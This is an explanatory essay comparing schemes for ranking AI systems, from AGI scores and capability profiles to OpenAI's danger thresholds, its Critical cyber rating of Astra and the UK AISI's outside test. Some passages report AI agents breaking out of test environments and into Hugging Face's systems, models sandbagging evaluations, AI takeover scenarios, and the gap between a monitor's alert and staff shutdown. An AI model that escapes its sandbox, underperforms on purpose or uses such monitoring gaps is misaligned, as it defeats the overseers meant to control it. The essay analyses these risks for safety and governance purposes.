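*A Definition of AGI* adds up points, which avoids the word "most". Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published it in October 2025 with 32 co-authors, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Kevin McGrew, a specialist in intelligence testing. They based it on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many different tests and using factor analysis to find groups of tests on which scores rise and fall together.

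The map has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. McGrew's version lists 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks's team dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and built their ten areas from the rest.

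Each area is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. Smaller tests share out the points within an area. One test of long-term memory storage, for example, asks the AI to summarise the end of a novel draft from the day before. Two models had these scores:

| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
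| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The ten separate scores are more informative than the totals. GPT-5 gained most in reasoning, mathematics and hearing, while its score for storing new memories stayed at zero. Users can get round that weakness by putting everything the model needs into a very long prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this inefficient and say it fails on tasks lasting days or weeks. They also warn that such workarounds make a system look more general than it is.

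Both totals are now old, although the website for *A Definition of AGI* still gives them and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still uses them. The 57% is the score of a model from 2025, so it doesn't measure the state of AI at the end of 2026.

The equal weights are easy to criticise, since drawing circles quickly with a mouse is worth one point, the same as all of planning. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weights would be reasonable and that the results depend on the choice. If memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine areas shared the remaining 80% equally, GPT-5 would fall from 57% to about 51% and GPT-4 from 27% to 24%.

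A more serious objection is to adding the scores at all. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that an average lets strengths hide weaknesses. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. GPT-4 and GPT-5 then both get zero, because each has a zero for memory storage. That seems too harsh, since GPT-5 is plainly more capable. But Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which fits multiplication better than addition. They also acknowledge that a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the ten scores alongside the total.

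Another objection is that the ten areas are based on how abilities vary among people, and AI abilities may not group in the same way. Repeating a list of digits backwards is some evidence of a good working memory in a person, but a program of a few lines can do it perfectly and do nothing else. Morris and colleagues had already cautioned that tests designed for people may not measure the same ability in a computer. The human template also leaves out advantages that people lack. Keep the Future Human points out that an AI can copy itself along with everything it has learned, which could matter a lot for safety.

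Hendrycks and colleagues defend the template on the grounds that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. That is a fair reason to start there, and it supports using the score to measure how closely an AI resembles a person, but it gives much less support to using the score to measure danger.

### Profiles and stages

Google DeepMind's later proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, rates AI systems on separate faculties and gives no total score. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions (including planning and self-restraint). Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. Testers would give the same private tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults who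 had finished secondary school, then report the share of those people the system outperforms on each faculty.

The comparison group differs from the one in Levels of AGI, which would compare an AI programmer only with adults who can program. Most adults can't program, so a system that programs worse than nearly every professional might still outperform most of the new sample. Readers therefore need to know who a "90th percentile" system was compared with. Aguilera Briones notes that comparisons with "the average human" also don't specify which tasks count or under what conditions people attempt them.

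So far the proposal contains only profiles of hypothetical systems. Ryan Burnell and the other researchers behind it found large gaps in the available tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. They also leave out propensities, such as how willing a system is to take risks, and say these need separate tests. A high score on all ten faculties would therefore not show that a system was safe to use.

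OpenAI's five stages are much simpler. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that the company had shown its staff a scale with these steps:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents, which can take actions for a user.
4. Innovators, which can help to invent things.
5. Organisations, which can do the work of a whole organisation.

OpenAI placed itself on the first step at the time and said it was close to the second. The list is easy to remember and works well enough as a company's product plan, but it works less well as a ranking because a system doesn't have to reach the steps in order. AlphaFold, for example, helped scientists make discoveries but couldn't hold a conversation. The short descriptions also don't include criteria for passing each step, so a company has a lot of freedom in deciding when it has reached one.

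### Milestones in AI research

Some forecasters put less weight on general ability and focus on how well AI does one kind of work, AI research. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, uses a series of milestones. The first definition below comes from Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the rest come from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

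- Automated Coder: the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- Superhuman AI Researcher: the AI can do all of a company's AI research, so human researchers are no longer needed.
- Superintelligent AI Researcher: the AI is further ahead of the company's best researcher than that person is ahead of the median one, by a factor of two.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: the AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks.
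- Superintelligence: the AI's lead over the best people is twice their lead over a typical professional, at virtually all mental tasks.

Research skill has no obvious scale on which to measure "twice the lead". The first two milestones don't have this problem, because they are defined by what a company could manage without.

The order of the early milestones follows from how AI research works. Researchers need code and what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. An Automated Coder lets a company set up experiments faster, but people still choose the experiments, and the supply of computing power still limits how many they can run. A Superhuman AI Researcher can also make those choices. After that, each AI can help build a better one. Whether progress then accelerates depends on whether the AIs' research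 taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. In some of the group's simulations, superintelligence follows within months, while in others progress stalls until more computing power arrives.

The forecasts have moved quickly. In August 2026, the three forecasters' median dates for an Automated Coder ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. By November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress a great deal. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%.

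Their main reason was an estimate from METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities. METR judged that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of an effect that large by November below 4%. Several simpler calculations, which extend recent trends, put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. Some of these rely on Anthropic employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them, which may be too high. The forecast has changed this much in three months and could change again, but readers can at least see which measurement led to the change.

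Safety forecasters like these milestones because the danger may change when AI reaches them. Once AI can do all the research, a company may go from one model to the next much faster, leaving less time for testing and for new rules. Lifland and colleagues also think companies are not on track to align such a system, meaning to make it reliably pursue the goals they intend. A misaligned system would then be designing its own successors. The group therefore calls for a pause in frontier development, or at least a much slower pace, before that point.

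An AI that can't hear or handle a mouse might still be an excellent AI researcher, and a general score could miss this. Hendrycks and colleagues allow for that by separating AGI from "Recursive AI", which can carry out the whole process of AI research without people. They note that some of the important types of AI on their list may arrive before AGI and others after it.

Ajeya Cotra gives another reason in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. People interpret phrases such as "virtually all cognitive tasks" so differently that it is unclear from their arguments about AGI what they expect to happen. Cotra wants to know whether AI could take over the world, and so proposes a self-sufficient population of AIs as a milestone. If every person suddenly died, these AIs could keep their power plants and chip factories running and keep making copies of themselves. An AI that killed everyone before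 reaching this point would also destroy itself. Cotra thinks such a population is more likely than not within ten years, which many people who believe AGI is already here would probably find absurd.

These milestones can be hard to see from outside. Whether a company would rather fire its engineers is a hypothetical choice, and outsiders depend on what the company tells them. Cotra expects a confusing period in which AIs do most of the work and nobody is sure how much the remaining people matter. Cotra also warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before taking precautions, because AIs might gain control while they still needed people for physical work. Milestones in AI research also don't show when a model can help someone make a biological weapon, which could happen first.

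## Sorting systems by dangerous ability

A company can test whether its model could help someone make biological weapons without first deciding how intelligent the model is. Several AI developers now take this approach by setting capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which they promise particular safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine developers that have them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

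On this view, safety doesn't require ranking models by intelligence. A model that is good at breaking into computer networks would cross a threshold for cyberattacks even if it ranked only as Emerging on Google DeepMind's grid. A threshold also gives a developer a specific job if the developer has promised to protect models above it from theft, whereas a score of 57% carries no duty. People who disagree about whether a model is an AGI can still agree that it shouldn't help anyone make a weapon.

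OpenAI's scheme is the most useful one to follow step by step, because in September 2026 one of its models reached the top tier.

### From a hazard to a rating

OpenAI starts by choosing hazards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an ability gets thresholds only if it creates a risk that meets five conditions:

- There is a plausible route from the ability to severe harm.
- Testers can measure the ability.
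- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- People could not already cause it with older tools, such as those of 2021.
- It would be immediate or impossible to put right.

OpenAI's scheme sorts models by three dangerous abilities: helping with biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI itself. A model below every threshold may still do a lot of harm, for instance by helping with fraud. OpenAI handles smaller harms through other rules.

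Each ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High makes an existing danger significantly worse, and one at Critical creates a new kind of danger.

| Hazard | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives real help to someone with basic training in making a known threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process without people |
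| Cyberattacks | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or invents and carries out new attacks on such targets from only a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Automates AI research fully, or keeps progress at five times its 2024 speed for several months |

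OpenAI measures some of these abilities against a fixed date. It judges help with weapons relative to the tools of 2021, and help with research relative to 2024. If it compared each model only with the one before, a long series of small improvements might never cross a threshold.

The tiers rank models only within one hazard. If one model is High for biology and another is High for cyberattacks, the thresholds don't rank either above the other. This is the partial order described earlier, and it suits models with uneven abilities better than a single ladder does.

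OpenAI then runs automated tests with pass marks set in advance. It can follow them with slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or experts trying to get dangerous help from the model. The testers use the best harness available and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, because a determined attacker would look for ways round the refusals.

Tests can show that a model has an ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one. One clean success is usually enough to show an ability, but a model can fail despite having it because the testers wrote poor instructions, stopped too early or used a weak harness. The model may also have done badly on purpose, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

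A developer can respond by applying the safeguards whenever it can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. This rule is safer, but it doesn't specify how sure the developer has to be. No strong model will ever pass if the developer requires certainty, but the rule has no effect if intuition is enough.

The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group weighs all the evidence, not just a test score, and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs more tests. It then recommends safeguards. Senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process.

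So the company that wants to sell the model also grades it. OpenAI promises outside testing of risky models only "when available and feasible". There is also some doubt about who inside the company does the work. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes.

Outsiders can check some of this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its wide range of tests and its work with external testers, and gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades overall. But the index grades companies' practices, and a company with good practices can still misjudge a particular model. OpenAI supports a California bill, SB 813, to build up independent safety assessments. For now, the best reply to the objection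 is to compare a company's rating with someone else's test of the same model. This became possible for OpenAI's top tier in late 2026.

### Why the top tier applies before release

Once a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI's staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the harm could happen, match each with a safeguard, and give evidence that the safeguard works. They must cover both malicious users and the possibility that the model causes the harm on its own.

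At the High level, OpenAI must have these safeguards working before release and protect the model from theft during development. At the Critical level, it must also keep the risk sufficiently low throughout development, even for a model it never plans to release.

A sufficiently dangerous model can do harm before it has any customers. Thieves could steal its weights and run it without safeguards. The model could also do harm during training, since developers let models run programs and use tools while they learn. Self-improvement is the clearest case, because the danger comes from research inside the company. If AI speeds up that research enough, new abilities could appear faster than people can check them, whether or not the public has access.

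In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a test of hacking skill. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, counts at least three escapes from test environments in three weeks, all with safeguards deliberately lowered. Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, was not involved. Models below the top tier could therefore already harm outsiders during testing, which suggests that OpenAI had set the threshold for strict precautions during development too high.

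Another weakness of a rule that starts to apply when a model becomes Critical is that the dangerous model already exists by then, and stopping work on it doesn't remove it. OpenAI partly addresses this by extending the rule to models it forecasts will reach Critical, which helps to the extent that its forecasts are accurate.

In 2025 OpenAI also left much of the top tier unwritten. For all three hazards, its policy was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. *Scaling AI Safely*, an older FAS assessment of OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, criticizes this sort of gap. It calls the policies good on balance but underspecified and not conservative enough, and argues that promises by private companies can't replace public policy.

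### Other companies' tiers, and how the rules have changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 set out AI Safety Levels (ASL), based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use, which require stricter containment for more dangerous germs. ASL-2 was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities, and ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse.

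Anthropic's levels originally described both what a model could do and the safeguards it needed. In 2024 Anthropic began using capability thresholds to describe abilities and ASLs to describe only safeguards. This let it release Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 without having established that the model had crossed the threshold for help with weapons, because it couldn't rule that out. OpenAI similarly reports on capabilities and safeguards separately, and it acknowledges the parallel.

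Google DeepMind's 2024 Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels for each hazard, the points at which a model might pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. Despite their name, these levels are closer to OpenAI's High threshold than to its Critical one. A headline that a model has reached "a critical level" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which company's scheme it refers to.

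All three companies have changed their rules as models improved, which raises the suspicion that they move thresholds that become inconvenient. OpenAI's April 2025 revision gives some grounds for it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would stop checking models before release for the ability to manipulate people, for example to swing an election. OpenAI's reason was that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, and it now relies on its terms of service and on monitoring how people use its products. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a level for harmful manipulation five months later.

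The same revision moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of abilities that OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. It also removed the Low and Medium tiers because they had not affected the company's decisions in practice. That change is hard to object to, since a tier serves little purpose if it doesn't require the company to do anything.

The promises changed more. OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model with more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune. Since 2025 it has allowed the release of a model rated High if the safeguards are sufficient. It may also lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. To do so, it must confirm what the rival has done, announce the change publicly, judge that the overall risk won't meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival. In February 2026 Anthropic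 also dropped a promise to hold back unilaterally if its safeguards weren't ready, arguing that a pause by one company would achieve little while others carried on.

Revising thresholds is defensible. In 2023 nobody had much experience of testing for these abilities, and keeping a badly chosen threshold out of stubbornness would make no one safer. A better test of good faith is whether a company moves a threshold as a model approaches it. OpenAI did not move its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The two conditions it applied to Astra in September match those it published in April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) had stated in May that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

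### The first Critical rating

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyberattacks in February 2026. On August 7 it published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a short statement about Astra, which was still in development. The company had concluded the night before, based on tests over the previous few days and experts' assessments, that it could not rule out Critical ability.

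OpenAI then paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI became sure of the rating only 25 days later. If it had waited for proof, Astra would have spent those weeks under the weaker rules for a High model, so the "cannot rule out" standard was useful in this case.

On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. The tier was not the only reason, because OpenAI was also reacting to the Hugging Face break-in. The August 7 finding had a clearer effect on monitoring. OpenAI already required monitoring when strong models used tools in training and tests, and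 it now extended this to every use of Astra with tools. It estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the activity it covers, so the finding added substantially to its computing needs.

The 2025 rule had called for a halt until OpenAI specified its Critical safeguards. In August, OpenAI already had Astra but was still working out the new security requirements, and some training and testing of the model continued under the new controls. This satisfied the rule if those controls counted as the specified safeguards, and only OpenAI could decide whether they did.

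OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed the rating. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a private test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra again did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also had it examine a well-defended browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and worked out how to use them.

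This is strong evidence of ability, but whether it meets the definition is a matter of judgement. One route to Critical requires success against "many" well-defended critical systems, and OpenAI described only a few. "Many" causes the same difficulty here as "most" does in Levels of AGI. OpenAI said it based the rating on the investigation as a whole, and if the safeguards work, rating a system too high does less harm than rating it too low.

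OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as the company's most capable broadly deployed model so far and its first to reach Critical. The general public got the model without its most advanced hacking abilities. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that users could have it review code for security, but OpenAI had blocked it from creating working attacks. OpenAI planned to offer the advanced functions first to a small group of testers, then to more people working on defence.

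The Critical rating did not prevent the model's release, because OpenAI's rules allow release if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI has never set a numerical threshold for this, but it did report that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who can try repeatedly will still sometimes get past the refusals, so much depends on the monitoring and account checks behind the model.

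### An outside test of the rating

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published its own results on December 1. It had built Zero Energy, a simulated network belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive research. The network had strong security, and its designers had not planted a way in. AISI gave each model a goal but no instructions on how to reach it.

| Model | OpenAI's cyber rating | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
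|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The run counts come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), which reports that an unrelated fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The times and costs come from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Progress had been quick. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a model first completed the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network in April.

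OpenAI's rating predicted this result well. The second way a model can reach its Critical tier is by carrying out new attacks on a well-defended target when given only a general goal, which comes close to describing Zero Energy. The models on one side of the Critical threshold succeeded in all 23 completed runs, while the model on the other side never succeeded. This match partly answers the worry about self-grading, at least when a company has given itself the more burdensome grade.

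However, this comparison covers only three models, and the two that succeeded are also the newest, so one could have predicted the same results by assuming that newer models do better. To tell the two explanations apart, AISI would need to test a newer and generally stronger model that OpenAI had rated only High for cyberattacks.

The sharp split also depends on the difficulty of the test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on several sets of tasks. On tasks involving real software and hardware, the success rate rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra at the easy level, from 15% to 30% at the medium level and from 17% to 39% at the hard level. Neither model solved any task at the highest level, called Elite. The improvement is large, but both models can do some of the work. A threshold turns that improvement into a change from failing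 to passing, and Zero Energy happened to be at a difficulty where one model failed every time and the other succeeded every time.

The tier also hides differences between models with the same rating. GPT-6.2 Astra needed about 40% of the money and 36% of the time that GPT-6 Astra did, so an attacker with a fixed budget could try two and a half times as many targets with the newer model.

Zorz lists several reasons not to read the result as a forecast of real attacks. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, so the runs don't show what a member of the public could do with the released product. The network had automatic protection, but nobody was watching it or responding to alarms, and it was smaller and simpler than most companies' networks. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. On the other hand, AISI thought that a larger budget,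 a better harness or a human guide could improve the results, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures don't prove that it could never succeed with more help.

### Safety cases and the rules of autumn 2026

A rating describes what a model can do, but it doesn't show that a particular training run or product is safe. The Hugging Face break-in showed that a model below the top tier can still cause trouble in a badly protected setting. In August OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond the Preparedness Framework. It gave part of its answer on September 28 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

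A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk of some activity is acceptable. OpenAI draws comparisons with aviation and nuclear power, among other fields. The writer starts from a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For example, to support the claim that a model in training will not attack outside computers, the writer might argue that the model has no route to the internet, that a monitor would notice if it found one, and that staff could then stop it in time.

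If each of these three protections fails once in 100 attempts, and they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million attempts. But suppose the first two run on the same server, and the flaw that opens a route to the internet also switches off the monitor. Nobody would be warned to stop the model, so all three would fail together about once in 100 attempts. A rating such as "High" would not show this difference, but a written safety case should, because the writer has to state the assumption that the protections fail independently, and a reviewer can challenge it.

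Tiers are still useful within such an argument. OpenAI's framework allows a developer to argue, among other things, that a model can't carry out the harmful task on its own. This is the simplest case to make, and it covers most older models. Once a model is rated Critical for a hazard, the developer can no longer make this case for that hazard and has to show that the model doesn't try to do harm, that others can't make it do harm, or that something would stop it.

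OpenAI wants structured safety documents before any large reinforcement learning run continues, whatever the model's rating. Such a rule would have covered the models that the top tier missed. However, OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

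In November, OpenAI set out more concrete rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*. They apply to a model at three stages instead of taking effect when it crosses a threshold. During research, OpenAI keeps models in closed environments with no live internet access. Before staff can use a model widely, the company tests whether it behaves as intended, and it monitors the model closely afterwards. For public release, it adds protection against large-scale misuse.

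OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but someone or something has to notice the problem first. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, its systems aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff then had up to 30 minutes to determine whether it was a false alarm. That hour is short compared with the 15 hours GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed to get through the UK network, but a model could use it to copy stolen files or damage a poorly defended system.

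## Why some reject a single ranking

OpenAI's thresholds don't rank a model rated High for biology against one rated High for cyberattacks. Some researchers would go further and stop giving AI systems a single rank. Some of them keep levels but use separate scales for different abilities. Others drop general levels and assess only what a particular system can do in a particular use, such as whether a chatbot can safely advise patients.

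### How the order depends on the weights

Both groups object to adding up unlike abilities. Suppose that a hypothetical system A scores 95 in mathematics and 30 in long planning, meaning work with many steps spread over days or weeks. System B scores 60 in mathematics and 65 in long planning. To rank them, someone has to choose a weight *w* for mathematics, between 0 and 1, which leaves 1 − *w* for planning. The totals are then:

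- A: 95*w* + 30(1 − *w*) = 30 + 65*w*
- B: 60*w* + 65(1 − *w*) = 65 − 5*w*

A comes out ahead when 30 + 65*w* is greater than 65 − 5*w*, which happens only if *w* is more than 0.5.

| Weight on mathematics | A's total | B's total | Higher rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 49.5 | 63.5 | B |
| 0.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 | Tie |
| 0.7 | 75.5 | 61.5 | A |

A company that sells mathematics tutoring might reasonably choose 0.7, and a builder who wants an agent to manage a construction project might choose 0.3. No experiment could show that either is wrong, because they need different things.

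The choice of test also acts as a hidden weight. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that a small change in a benchmark score can reflect a large change in ability, or the reverse. If testers made the planning test easier, so that A scored 60 on it and B scored 80, A would need a weight of only about 0.36 to come first, although neither system had changed.

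This problem doesn't arise when one system is better at everything. If B's planning score were 25, A would rank higher under any weights. How much the problem matters in practice therefore depends on how often real systems are like A and B, each better than the other at something.

### Do test scores rise and fall together?

Defenders of a single ranking can reply that such pairs are unusual. If the models that do best at mathematics also tend to plan best, most weights will produce a similar order. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed this pattern in people in 1904. Those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single "general intelligence" as the cause.

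Researchers look for the same pattern in AI by treating models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. They then look for the single factor that accounts for the most variance, a standard measure of how much scores differ. With five benchmarks, that factor would account for about 20% of the variance if the benchmarks had nothing in common and 100% if they all gave the same results. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts the usual figure for people at 40–60%.

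The figure for language models is higher. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found 66%. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found 75%, and Krakauer found 90% in a much smaller sample.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variance one factor accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
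| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The studies used different tests and methods, so the table doesn't show that the factor is growing stronger. Ilić and Gignac also suspected that their benchmarks were too alike, which would inflate the figure. They declined to call the factor "artificial general intelligence", partly because they would expect a true AGI to do well on both spatial and verbal tests.

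Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation between two benchmarks' rankings is 0.73, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Even for benchmarks from different categories, the median is 0.68. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.73 means that two benchmarks disagree about which model is better for about 23% of pairs. Pairs like A and B are therefore a fairly large minority. Most of the disagreements involve models of similar overall strength, which are often the ones a buyer has to choose between.

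A strong common factor doesn't show that models have a single general ability. Among schoolchildren of all ages, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase as children grow up. Similarly, newer language models are better than older ones at nearly everything. Krakauer checked for this by removing the part of each score predicted by a model's release date and analysing the rest. The factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, so release date explains some of the pattern but not most of it.

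Model size is another possible cause. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public comparison of models, and found that the dominant factor looked like a stand-in for model size. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size affects several abilities, and those abilities determine the scores, with some measurement error. This statistical model no longer needed the dominant factor, and it predicted results on unseen benchmarks more accurately than an existing method that extends scaling laws, the formulas that relate performance to size. One number can therefore predict a model's scores fairly well even if it mostly reflects the model's size.

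Some patterns in benchmark scores remain after researchers remove the common factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one dimension fits its data very well, but that a second remains, which it calls "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models. In Krakauer's data, competition mathematics clusters with advanced science questions, while simple arithmetic problems cluster with short programming tasks.

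Krakauer sees signs of specialisation beneath the general factor, but the evidence is thin. The correlations left after removing that factor are mostly negative, averaging −0.24, but subtracting a nearly equal-weighted total from five scores would produce an average of about −0.25 anyway. Krakauer also reports that the factor's share fell to 64% after September 2024, but that figure rests on only four models. Researchers also disagree on the number of factors. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), whereas Ilić and Gignac found one.

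### Weaknesses that a common factor can't show

Factor analysis works only with differences between models, so it misses any weakness that all of them share. If every model scored 10% on a test that nearly all people pass, the test would contribute nothing to the common factor. Models can therefore have a strong common factor and still be very good at some tasks and weak at others that people find no harder.

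Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models from 2025 three tests that neuropsychologists use on people. In one, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can't contain one. Eleven people, relying on memory, averaged about 0.96 out of 1 on the easy picture version. GPT-5 scored 0.63 with pictures, even though it had a record of every earlier move. It scored 0.99 once the testers also described the boxes in words. Unlike people, who had trouble remembering where they had looked, the models had trouble using the information they were given.

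These scores are about a year old, and newer models may do better, but the problem for a ranking that compares AI with people is more lasting. Across the ten models, the combined score on the three tests had a correlation of 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. For one of the tests, a set of picture puzzles, the correlation was only 0.09. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* extends Epoch's single index to four skills partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single measure of difficulty suits both.

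### Profiles instead of ranks

Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four scales that each run from 0 to 5. Besides autonomy and generality, the scales cover efficacy and goal complexity. Efficacy is how much an agent can change its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter. Goal complexity runs from a single simple aim to many competing ones. They rate four systems as examples:

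| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

On every scale, Claude with tools matches or beats both AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, and the Waymo car matches or beats AlphaGo. Ranking the other three of the six pairs requires weighting the scales. For example, the car has more autonomy and efficacy than Claude but performs a narrower range of tasks.

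Kasirzadeh and Gabriel keep the scales separate because each one calls for a different precaution, and a single rank would hide which precautions a system needs. An agent with high autonomy may need constant monitoring and a way for people to override it. High efficacy calls for protection against physical damage. Complex goals make it harder to check whether an agent did what its user meant. A very general agent can cause trouble in several industries at once, so rules for one industry may not be enough.

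The profiles still involve some weighting. The efficacy score combines an agent's degree of control with the type of environment, so an agent with slight influence over the physical world gets the same score, 3, as one with complete control of a simulation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that these weights may need to change. They also warn that a profile describes a system in a particular setup, and that giving the same model new tools or a memory can change its profile.

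The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, applied a similar idea to human abilities in its AI Capability Indicators (2025). The indicators cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, handling objects, and robotic intelligence. Each of these nine scales has five levels, and the top one corresponds to human ability. The OECD placed the AI of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on all nine. Those ratings are now old, but the format suits a government that wants to know how AI might affect one kind of work. For example, a ministry planning for translators can look at just the language scale.

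### Autonomy as a choice

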